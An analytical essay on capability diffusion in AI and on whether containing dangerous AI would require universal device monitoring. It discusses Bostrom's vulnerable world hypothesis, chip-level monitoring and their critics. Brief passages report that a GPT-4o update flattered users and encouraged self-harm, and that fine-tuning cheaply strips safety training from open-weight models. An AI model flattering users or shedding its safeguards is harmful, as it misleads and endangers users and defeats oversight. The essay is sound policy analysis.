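# Monitoring computers to contain dangerous AI: capability diffusion and the police-state objection

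## What is the dilemma between the spread of AI and the monitoring of computers?

Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI ability from the few organisations that first have it to many smaller ones, and eventually to individuals. This is a problem for safety policy because rules that bind a few large developers protect people only while no one else has the dangerous ability. Some writers conclude that a central authority would eventually have to observe what runs on every computer, including personal ones (universal device monitoring). Others object that a state with that power would be a police state, one that watches and controls ordinary life without effective legal limits. A narrower proposal, chip-level monitoring, would track only the specialised processors that large AI systems need and the data centres that hold them.

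### Training, running and publishing a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an algorithm feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, so its performance gradually improves. Inference is the use of the finished model. When someone types a question, the computer passes it through the network to produce an answer, without changing the weights.

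Both activities are arithmetic, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers, and engineers count the work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a typical AI chip (a processor built for large AI workloads), can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second, and the paper assumes that it reaches about 30 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, one H100 would need roughly 2,100 years to train GPT-4, and ten thousand would need about eleven weeks. A developer therefore needs thousands of chips, with fast networking between them because they all work on the same set of weights and have to keep exchanging results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing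 a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, because training processes trillions of words and an answer requires processing only one conversation. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a single copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips. Smaller models need much less, and the image generator Stable Diffusion already ran on a phone in 2023, if slowly. Running models does take up most of the AI chips in use, but that is because companies serve millions of customers at once, which someone who wants one copy for one purpose doesn't need to do.

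Whether someone can get a copy of an AI model depends on the developer, who can keep the weights on private servers and sell access, or publish them. Anyone with enough hardware can run or alter a published model, called an open-weight model, and nobody can take it back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b because it had published the weights, which people now download more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI stopped distributing that model, every existing copy would still work.

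People who run their own copy of a model can easily remove the developer's safeguards. They can leave out any filter that sits outside the model, and a little further training removes the refusals inside it. Sastry and colleagues mention researchers who stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one graphics chip. Developers have since tried to harden open models against such tampering, but an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research that undid such protections with fewer than 100 training examples.

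### Four premises

With these facts in hand, one can set out the dilemma as an argument from four premises:

1. Some AI capability is catastrophic in the wrong hands, or in careless ones.
2. The cost of that capability falls until individuals can afford it.
3. Only the monitoring of every computer would then prevent its use.
4. Such monitoring makes a police state.

Someone who accepts all four premises has to choose between the catastrophe and the police state. Containment, the attempt to restrict a dangerous capability to approved actors, would work only by sacrificing political freedom. Avoiding this choice requires rejecting a premise, and the camps in this debate differ mainly in which one they reject.

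The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2023), in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, rejects premise 1. He sees no credible existential threat from AI, and he thinks the scenarios people worry about are less concrete than nuclear war or pandemics. A weaker objection to premise 1 is that a model may supply knowledge without supplying the laboratory, materials or practical skill that an attack requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as unsettled for biological and chemical weapons. It notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices, and that it is hard to assess how much material barriers still limit attackers.

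Premise 2 is harder to deny outright. Sastry and colleagues stress that better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of any fixed level of capability every year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best downloadable models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. But the cost of reaching the frontier has risen over the same period. If a capability is dangerous because its owner is ahead of everyone else, defenders will have something better by the time individuals can afford it, and the premise is far less worrying. If the capability is dangerous in absolute terms, as a recipe for a pathogen might be, the defenders' lead helps much less. Developers could also get around premise 2 by filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data for open models. Casper and colleagues report real successes with biological topics,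 but also a test on gpt-oss in which one version of filtering failed. Filtering only affects the models of developers who do it, though, so it seems more likely to delay the problem than to solve it.

Advocates of chip-level monitoring dispute premise 3. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to leave consumer hardware alone and concentrate on industrial-scale computing, which no private person owns. They consider this a temporary answer, because they expect many capabilities, including risky ones, to become achievable on what they call "ungovernable" compute. They want society to use the interval to build defences with the more powerful systems it can still govern. So they deny premise 3 for now, and they also reject the word "only" in it, because defence is an alternative to surveillance.

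The remaining option is to reject premise 4 by arguing that monitoring need not reveal much to the people who run it. Sastry and colleagues discuss hardware that might show a regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules. They have large computing clusters in mind, and it is much less clear whether anything similar could work on billions of private devices.

### Training, possession and use

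Premise 3 is about preventing "use", but an authority could look for three different things, and much of the disagreement comes from people having different ones in mind.

A monitoring regime could look for the training of a dangerous model, which at the frontier is a conspicuous industrial activity. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. An inspector can learn a lot from how many chips a site has and how long they run, without reading anybody's messages. Small training runs are harder to detect. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations, which about 130 H100s could perform in a month or less on the assumptions above. Any regime that counts large clusters would miss the $200 job on Llama 2.

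A dangerous model is stored as a file, so an authority would have to search the storage of private machines to find it. Togelius points out that a typical desktop computer, and even some phones, could hold the largest models of 2023. He adds that the same ones and zeroes can pass for ordinary text or for weights, so the file may not be recognizable as a model. An owner could also encrypt it. Such a search is much more intrusive than counting chips because it has to cover everything else on the disk, although it could in principle be limited to occasional inspections, perhaps with a warrant.

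Use is the most intrusive of the three to detect. The authority would need to see what a processor is doing as it runs. Recognising that a model is running would not be enough, because the same model can help one person plan an attack and others do their homework, so a person or program would have to read the requests. Companies that run models on their own servers already do some of this. They check who their customers are, watch for misuse and enforce their terms of service, as Casper and colleagues describe. When a person runs an open-weight model at home, no company handles the requests, so the monitoring would have to happen on that person's own computer.

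Advocates of monitoring usually talk about training, while the police-state objection is strongest against searches for possession or use. Both sides can be right about their own target, but the two problems become linked when somebody publishes the weights of a dangerous model, because people can then have the capability without doing the training that regulators know how to detect.

### How the argument developed

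The idea of using global surveillance to guard against AI predates the systems that people worry about now. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), first released as a technical report in 2013, surveys proposals for preventing catastrophic harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks. It has a section on international mass surveillance. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, had suggested that early AI systems could search the results of wiretapping and mass surveillance to check that nobody was building a more advanced design. He also suggested that machines could serve as treaty inspectors with unlimited access to a state's secrets, provided they could report only violations. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had discussed a network of AGIs that would watch the world and police other AGIs.

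Sotala and Yampolskiy called large-scale surveillance ethically problematic, doubted that it would get political support at the time for the sake of AGI alone, and saw no clear way to define what the watchers should look for. They also doubted a proposal to make surveillance tolerable by automatically removing private details, since researchers had repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous data. They wrote that the amount of surveillance needed depends on how easily someone could develop AGI in secret, and noted that advanced research tends to need large investments, which a less elaborate effort might detect. The later argument for monitoring chips is similar. Because the worry at that stage was that developers might build a machine nobody could control, they focused on training and wrote little about a private person misusing a finished model.

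In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) shifted the focus to individuals. He argued that if some invention let anyone cause mass destruction, civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to survive it. His main examples came from biology and nuclear physics, and he left open whether such an invention exists.

Togelius published his objection on 1 November 2023, two days after a US executive order had told developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. He sets aside his doubts about the threat and asks what effective regulation would involve if the threat were real. He disagrees with the common answer that governments could control AI as they control nuclear weapons. A bomb needs uranium, which is mined slowly and expensively in certain places, and centrifuges to enrich it, which a few manufacturers make solely for that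 purpose. The effort costs billions of dollars and involves thousands of people, so outsiders can track it, and a bomb design from the internet is of little use on its own. Strict control also places little burden on society, because the weapons have no other practical use and civilian nuclear power can stay in large plants.

Togelius thinks none of this holds for AI. It uses first-year college mathematics and runs on any computer, of which there are billions. Regulating a single method, such as models above a certain number of parameters, would not work, because researchers have repeatedly reached similar results by different methods and would do so again. Regulation would therefore have to cover computing in general, and some organisation would need the authority to monitor what people do on their own laptops and phones and to stop whatever it currently counts as advanced AI. Because people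 now write, talk and watch almost everything through computers, he regards this as surveillance beyond anything the Stasi had, and he would sacrifice almost anything to avoid it. He proposes banning attempts to regulate large models and instead regulating particular products, such as credit scoring.

His argument supports premises 3 and 4 if premise 1 is true, and it is strongest on possession and use. On training, he too quickly assumes that a computer can do in a lifetime what it can do in principle. A laptop can perform every operation that went into GPT-4, but an H100 would need two millennia to perform them all, and a laptop far longer. His point about changing methods also weakens a rule about chips less than a rule about parameters, because an inspector can count chips without knowing which algorithm they run. He mentions that developers might one day spread a large training run over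 many ordinary machines, which would restore much of his case.

Sastry and colleagues defend the nuclear comparison that Togelius rejects, likening AI chips to uranium and its enrichment plants. They think chips are easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chip production depend on a single company, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. However, chips are harder to catch at a border because they give off no radiation. By their own account, the comparison's more serious weakness is that the release of weights has no obvious nuclear parallel. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs enriched uranium, but published weights let a person with moderate technical skill use a model without paying to train it. They conclude that governments should act before dangerous weights become widely available.

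## Why would anyone conclude that everybody must be watched?

The case for universal surveillance rests largely on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which is about technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, and nobody can put one back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, so a civilisation that keeps inventing will eventually draw it and will almost certainly be devastated unless it has changed how it governs itself.

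### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bombs turned out to need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

In this alternative history, Szilard sees the danger and tries to keep the discovery quiet. He can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if he gets President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, some of the students who have lost their field guess the reason, and scientists abroad make the same discovery on their own. The government could restrict the ingredients instead, but civilisation needs metal, people hide batteries,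 and broken glass lies about for decades. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities. The surviving authorities enforce a ban on glass and electricity with paid informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one.

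We now know that this recipe doesn't work, but Bostrom points out that nobody knew that in 1933 and that we owe it to luck rather than policy. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. The United States built one type of thermonuclear bomb for about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 money. So the difficulty of making the material, rather than the cost of energy, has mainly kept the bomb from individuals.

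### The conditions for devastation

Bostrom thinks a black ball would be fatal only in what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, the present state of the world, which he defines by three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** Preventive policing means stopping a prohibited act before it happens, by surveillance and interception. States punish many murders, but they can't make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to commit one.
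- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, under these conditions, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The easier the technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to qualify, and vice versa. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one team anywhere would have to succeed. Nuclear weapons that were truly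 easy to make would also qualify. No individual could destroy hundreds of cities, but hundreds of people would each destroy one without needing to coordinate.

Bostrom describes other vulnerabilities that have little to do with fanatics. States might gain an overwhelming advantage from striking first, or billions of people might each contribute slightly to a much worse version of global warming. Watching individuals helps less with these problems, which mostly require global governance.

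Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. In the Great Depression, by comparison, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know how bad the default outcome has to be before it outweighs reasonable objections to surveillance and world government.

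The threshold is still very high, and people who cite the hypothesis in debates about AI don't always notice this. Killing 1.2 billion people would take roughly 400,000 attacks on the scale of 11 September 2001. An AI system that helped terrorists carry out several such attacks a year would be a very serious problem, but it wouldn't be a black ball, and Bostrom's argument wouldn't by itself justify watching everybody to stop it.

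### Eliminating the alternatives

Bostrom is looking for a solution that would work whatever the black ball turned out to be. Several measures that fail this test are still useful.

Halting all invention would work in principle, but he thinks it is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This can delay the danger, but it does not solve the problem if destruction stays easier than protection.

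Secrecy fails because other people can rediscover the secret. Scientists also have few ways to keep secrets. An author rejected by one journal can try a less strict one or a personal website. When researchers argued in public about whether to publish certain bird-flu results, they may have drawn more attention to the results.

Restricting materials works when they are scarce, as uranium is. Bostrom dismisses such restrictions because they fail if the materials are already everywhere when someone discovers what they can do. Chip-level monitoring is a restriction on materials, but his reason doesn't apply to it until ordinary hardware can do the work of AI chips.

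Deterrence fails because some members of the apocalyptic residual don't mind dying or going to prison, and would act even if the police were certain to catch them afterwards.

Changing people's motives is the least obvious failure. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, not by half. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a future technology. It might be one, a thousand or a million, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of would-be destroyers therefore helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10 per cent of a range of three orders and 5 per cent of a range of six. Screening people works better in the first few years after a discovery,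 when only the staff of certain laboratories could use it.

That leaves preventive policing good enough to intercept anybody who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Policing one country isn't enough if a single attacker in a lax country could kill billions, so Bostrom adds global governance strong enough to make every state take part. A state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would resemble a failed state that harbours pirates, even if it were otherwise well run.

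Part of this conclusion follows from the definition, because a technology counts as a Type-1 vulnerability only if the world's ordinary defences fail against it. Someone who replies that a good vaccine would stop the pathogen is denying that the pathogen is a Type-1 vulnerability, and might well be right. So the argument is more secure than it looks if such a technology exists, but it gives no evidence that one does. Bostrom also recommends starting with partial measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine.

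### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces.

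The system's software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them, and both people and programs watch the officers for abuse. In a variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymised clip, and the authorities get the original only if at least ten vote to investigate. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of the other ways someone could use such a system.

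He notes that the authorities would not have to break encryption, since they could see everything people type and have on their screens. A tag records someone starting an AI program, but the model can then run for days on an unattended machine with nothing on the screen. A government that feared AI would therefore probably need to monitor activity inside the computer as well.

Bostrom doesn't estimate what all this would cost, but he says that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to about $1.08 trillion. World output that year was about $88 trillion at market exchange rates, which puts the cost at 1.2 per cent, slightly above his limit. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, output was about $135 trillion and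 the cost is 0.8 per cent, so his claim holds. Market rates seem more appropriate for cameras and data centres, which countries buy at world prices, and purchasing power parity for the wages of local officers. The difference matters little, since even 1.2 per cent of output would be a small price for protection against devastation.

The $140 itself is more doubtful. It allows 38 cents a day to record, transmit, store and interpret a person's whole day, and to pay the people who review it. One officer who costs $20,000 a year would use up the allowance for 143 wearers, so software would have to do nearly all the watching. Bostrom still expects the system, if it works as advertised, to save money overall by almost eliminating many ordinary crimes.

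### How much interception is enough

An example with assumed numbers shows why he asks for such extreme reliability. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, and one in a million of 8 billion people is 8,000. Suppose that a single success would be a catastrophe, as with the pathogen, and each of these people independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding in any year. There would be eight catastrophes a year on average, and the chance of a year without one would be 0.999 to the power of 8,000, or about 0.03 per cent.

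| Measure | Expected catastrophes a year | Chance of a year without one | Chance of ten years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.03% | practically nil |
| Halve the residual | 4 | 2% | practically nil |
| Cut the residual by 90% | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| Intercept 99% of attempts | 0.08 | 92% | 45% |
| Intercept 99.9% of attempts | 0.008 | 99% | 92% |
| Intercept 99.99% of attempts | 0.0008 | 99.9% | 99% |

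In this example, intercepting 99.9 per cent of attempts raises the chance of a safe year from almost zero to 99 per cent, but the chance of getting through a century safely is still only about 45 per cent. No police force prevents anything close to 99.9 per cent of a common crime.

The calculation multiplies the number of would-be attackers by each one's chance of success and by the share of attempts that escape interception. A thousandfold reduction in any of these has almost exactly the same effect. Bostrom chooses interception because he doesn't think anyone can cut the number of would-be attackers a thousandfold. But a vaccine or a scarce ingredient that made success a thousand times less likely would work just as well, so someone can accept the arithmetic and still prefer defence to surveillance.

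The inputs are also guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them. If only 80 people in the world had both the motive and the persistence, and each had one chance in 100,000 of succeeding in a given year, the probability of a safe year would be 99.9 per cent without any surveillance. The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful too. Bostrom expects that one successful attack would spread the idea everywhere and encourage others, and a trick that fooled the monitoring software once would probably fool it again. The example also ignores false alarms, which would be a serious problem for any system that watches 8 billion people.

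### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom thinks it could be too late to start building a surveillance system once somebody finds a black ball. A reliable system would take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support, and there might be only hours or days of warning. He imagines a laboratory publishing a paper one week and a blogger explaining the next how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. International agreement is even slower. Both superpowers accepted during the Cold War that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

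Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it switched off. The danger, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", is that a later government could switch it on. He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate, and showing officials only the information they legitimately need. He adds that a careful project in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, if the alternative is a worse system that a frightened government hastily builds after an attack. That is possible, but it depends on the project staying careful, and Bostrom says the likelihood of this in practice needs further study.

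Nick Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He doesn't recommend the Panopticon, though readers often think he does. He acknowledges that such powers could help despots, and declines to judge the overall balance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be at all confident that it is false.

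### From malice to carelessness

The Type-1 argument so far depends on people who want to cause destruction. AI changes this if a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could cause the disaster by itself. Bostrom doesn't try to show in his paper that such a system could do so, and anyone who rejects that premise can ignore this extension. If the premise is true, the argument also applies to everyone who might build or run a dangerous system by mistake.

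His framework covers some accidents. A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk that devastates civilisation without anyone intending harm. He uses the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo to show how experts can miss such a risk. The scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatonnes, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two main isotopes of lithium would not contribute. In a note on AI, he describes a race in which the leading developer must either launch a superintelligent machine before it is safe or lose the lead to someone who takes greater risks.

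Those examples involve a handful of powerful organisations. If the capability spreads, another problem becomes more important, which Bostrom mentions in passing and which he and his colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a step alone, and they judge its safety honestly but imperfectly, the most optimistic of them effectively decides. If 100 groups could release a catastrophic system and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it was safe, the chance that at least one would release it is about 63 per cent.

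Careless people can also cause more catastrophes than malicious ones because there are more of them. Suppose a million people run powerful systems and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of losing control with catastrophic results. That makes ten expected catastrophes a year, compared with eight from the 8,000 malicious people above, even though each careless person is a hundred times less likely to cause one.

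Careless builders don't want to die, so warnings, safer tools and legal liability could influence many of them, though none of these would move the apocalyptic residual. Measures milder than universal monitoring therefore have a better chance of working on the careless. But careless builders are harder to recognise, because they aren't hiding anything, have no violent plans, and do work that looks like ordinary research. The authority would have to judge whether the system itself was dangerous, and its builder would already have misjudged that.

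Nielsen notes that proposals for provably safe AI seem to help only if good actors build the AI. He would rather see people work out whether surveillance could come with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks and leave people at least as free as they are today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance" and doesn't claim to know how to design it.

### Objections to the hypothesis

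Catherine Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the residual is as dangerous as Bostrom's argument suggests. Some terrorists use violence to reach a goal, and governments can sometimes negotiate with them. Nobody can bargain with people who want destruction for its own sake, but there are fewer of them and she expects them to be less competent. She also observes that it already seems possible to do terrible things and some people would like to, yet the worst hasn't happened. Either catastrophes are harder to cause than they appear, or the people who want them are less capable, or existing prevention works better than most people realise.

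Bostrom's defenders can reply that the hypothesis concerns technology that takes no competence to use, so a safe record from a time when mass destruction was difficult is weak evidence against it. They can also point out, as he does, that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. I think this reply defeats a general dismissal of the hypothesis. But Brewer's observation is good evidence that, with present technology, a determined person's yearly chance of success is far below the 0.1 per cent in the example, and anyone who thinks AI will change this needs to show how.

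The size of the residual may also depend on what governments do. In *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, a reply published in *Global Policy*, as Bostrom's paper was, the astronomer Milan M. Ćirković (2025) proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the residual. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, surveillance that drifts toward totalitarianism would create some of the people it is supposed to catch.

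A novel is weak evidence for this, although the mechanism is believable. How much this effect matters depends on how well the surveillance works. If a regime intercepts 99.9 per cent of attempts but makes the residual ten times larger, the chance of a safe year in the example falls from 99 to 92 per cent, which is still far higher than without surveillance. If it intercepts only 90 per cent, a tenfold increase cancels the entire safety benefit, and people have still lost their privacy.

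Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, accepts for the sake of argument that the urn holds black balls and concludes that people should draw faster. He supposes that every dangerous technology has at least one antidote. Engineered pathogens, for example, might be countered by vaccines and protective equipment. Drawing one ball at a time is safe only if the antidote comes out first, whereas drawing many together may bring out both at once. If the black ball comes first, faster progress shortens the wait for the antidote. He distrusts official attempts to pick out the dangerous research. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers, for instance, would restrict companies that want fuel for power stations more than governments that want bombs. He also thinks a global surveillance state might increase the risk of catastrophe.

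Bostrom allows for antidotes, since in his account a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. The disagreement is about the gap before that happens. With eight expected catastrophes a year, the gap would have to be under five days for a 90 per cent chance of survival, and research could not plausibly speed up that much. With 0.08 a year, the gap could last about sixteen months for the same chance, and faster research might matter a great deal. Antidotes must also be distributed after they are invented. An attacker needs to use a pathogen only once in one place, while defenders need vaccines or masks wherever it spreads. Tabarrok's argument is much better for dangers that build up slowly than for easy nukes.

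Ćirković wants researchers to map the space of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a video game, and identify the catastrophic ones, Bostrom's "black balls", in time to avoid developing them. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car without knowing every part because he knows what the groups of parts do and which tend to fail. He presents the idea as an addition to Bostrom's proposals. But such a map would also help people who might misuse it, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself produce dangerous information. Nielsen thinks something like this has already happened with AI, where early warnings seem to have inspired several power-seeking people to start what became the leading companies.

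It is also unclear what evidence could settle the matter. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, under which such near-inevitable destruction is extremely unlikely even without new forms of control. He thinks most people working on advanced technology assume this without having argued for it. Someone could refute the Friendly World Hypothesis by inventing a cheap way to end civilisation, but that wouldn't prove the disaster had been near-inevitable. Nor can anyone survey every technology that might ever exist.

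A long record of safety doesn't prove much either. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire is practically unknown there until chemists learn to make oxygen and a strong spark, and the first fire then burns everything. He hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example shows why the inhabitants' long experience of safety would mislead them. He adds that a technology's destructiveness also depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. Likewise, an AI model that would be a black ball in one society could be a manageable hazard in another that had prepared for it.

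## How quickly does a frontier capability reach individuals?

How long a society has to prepare for a dangerous model depends on how quickly other people get the same capability as its first developer. They can train an equivalent model once training becomes cheap enough, or get hold of a finished one. Individuals will probably have to wait years before they can afford to train a model at today's frontier, but finished models of roughly frontier quality have recently reached them within months.

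### The access effect and the performance effect

Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from examples like this and builds a simple model of who gets which capabilities, and when.

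In their model, compute efficiency is the amount of performance a dollar buys. It rises when better hardware provides more arithmetic operations per dollar or better algorithms get more performance from each operation. A given level of performance then becomes cheaper, so more people can afford it, which is called the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which benefits the people who could already afford the old level. This is called the performance effect.

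Suppose a capability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. A large AI company, a medium-sized firm and a hobbyist each spend a constant amount on training, and at first none of them can reach that level. As training becomes more efficient, the company reaches it first, then the firm, and eventually the hobbyist. By then the company is well past that level and may have found further capabilities that nobody else has. A capability can therefore spread to everyone without the leader losing its lead.

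The company with the largest budget will probably be the first to encounter a dangerous capability. This is a good reason to start with rules for a few large developers, and it gives everyone else some warning. But the warning period ends, because the access effect continues as long as efficiency keeps improving, so Pilz and colleagues expect oversight of the largest developers to address the most severe risks only temporarily.

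The rule that the biggest spender reaches a capability first has exceptions. Some specialised models need little computing power. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training the first AlphaFold protein predictor took 10²⁰ operations, about a thousandth of what OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took. The desktop computer in the example below could perform that many in under two weeks, so a small group might be the first to build a dangerous tool of this kind. A large developer can also have a dangerous capability without knowing it, because some abilities are discovered only after the public starts using a model. The warning period may then end before anyone notices that it has begun.

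The model also makes assumptions that the paper later relaxes. Leading developers have increased their spending rather than keeping it constant. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020 and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, so the leaders pulled further ahead than efficiency alone would have taken them. They also publish less. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4, so smaller developers no longer share in every improvement. Performance ceilings have the opposite effect, because once a task is nearly solved, the leader has little left to gain and others catch up. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s.

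### How long until a desktop could do the training?

If efficiency improves at a steady rate, the cost of a fixed capability after *t* years is

cost after *t* years = initial cost ÷ (*e* × *h*)ᵗ

Each year, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed by a factor of *e*, and better hardware raises the number of operations per dollar by a factor of *h*. Pilz and colleagues cite research that found the price-performance of machine-learning processors doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which makes *h* about 1.4. That may be somewhat low, because chips that use less precise numbers have provided up to another factor of ten.

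A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the 2023 US executive order required developers to report, would take a desktop computer about 33,000 years. This assumes the desktop delivers 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year of continuous work, or about 95 trillion a second, which is roughly a third of what an H100 achieves in practice on the assumptions used earlier. Yearly improvements must multiply to 33,000 to cut the run to one year, which takes log(33,000) ÷ log(*e* × *h*) years.

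If *e* is 3, the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 every year, and a desktop could do the job after a little over seven years. If *e* is 6, it takes about five years, and if *e* is 16, a little over three. The owner would then have to buy a new computer to benefit from the better hardware, and leave it running for a year.

Past cases are closer to the slow end. The ImageNet price fell from $1,000 to $5 in four years, a factor of 3.8 a year. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, a factor of about 3.2 a year. These factors include improvements in hardware as well as algorithms, so they correspond to an *e* between 2 and 3.

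Most of the reduction comes from algorithms, which contribute a factor of about 2,900 over the seven years with *e* at 3, compared with about 11 from hardware. The desktop would be ready only about two years later if chips stopped improving altogether, but it would take 31 years instead of seven if algorithms stopped improving.

The choice of computer and training run has a fairly small effect on the date, because the improvements compound. With *e* at 3, a run five times as large becomes feasible only about a year later. A club of enthusiasts with a hundred desktops would be able to do the same run about three years before someone with one, provided they could make the machines work together. The formula leaves out other things that a trainer needs, including suitable data and considerable engineering skill, so it gives the date when the computing becomes feasible, and somebody may not succeed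 until later.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

The weak point of the calculation is *e*. Published estimates for language models range from 1.1 to 300 a year, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. The essay's best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

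The value of 16 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is the median of the trends the researcher fitted, despite the 60 in the title. The researcher expected about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

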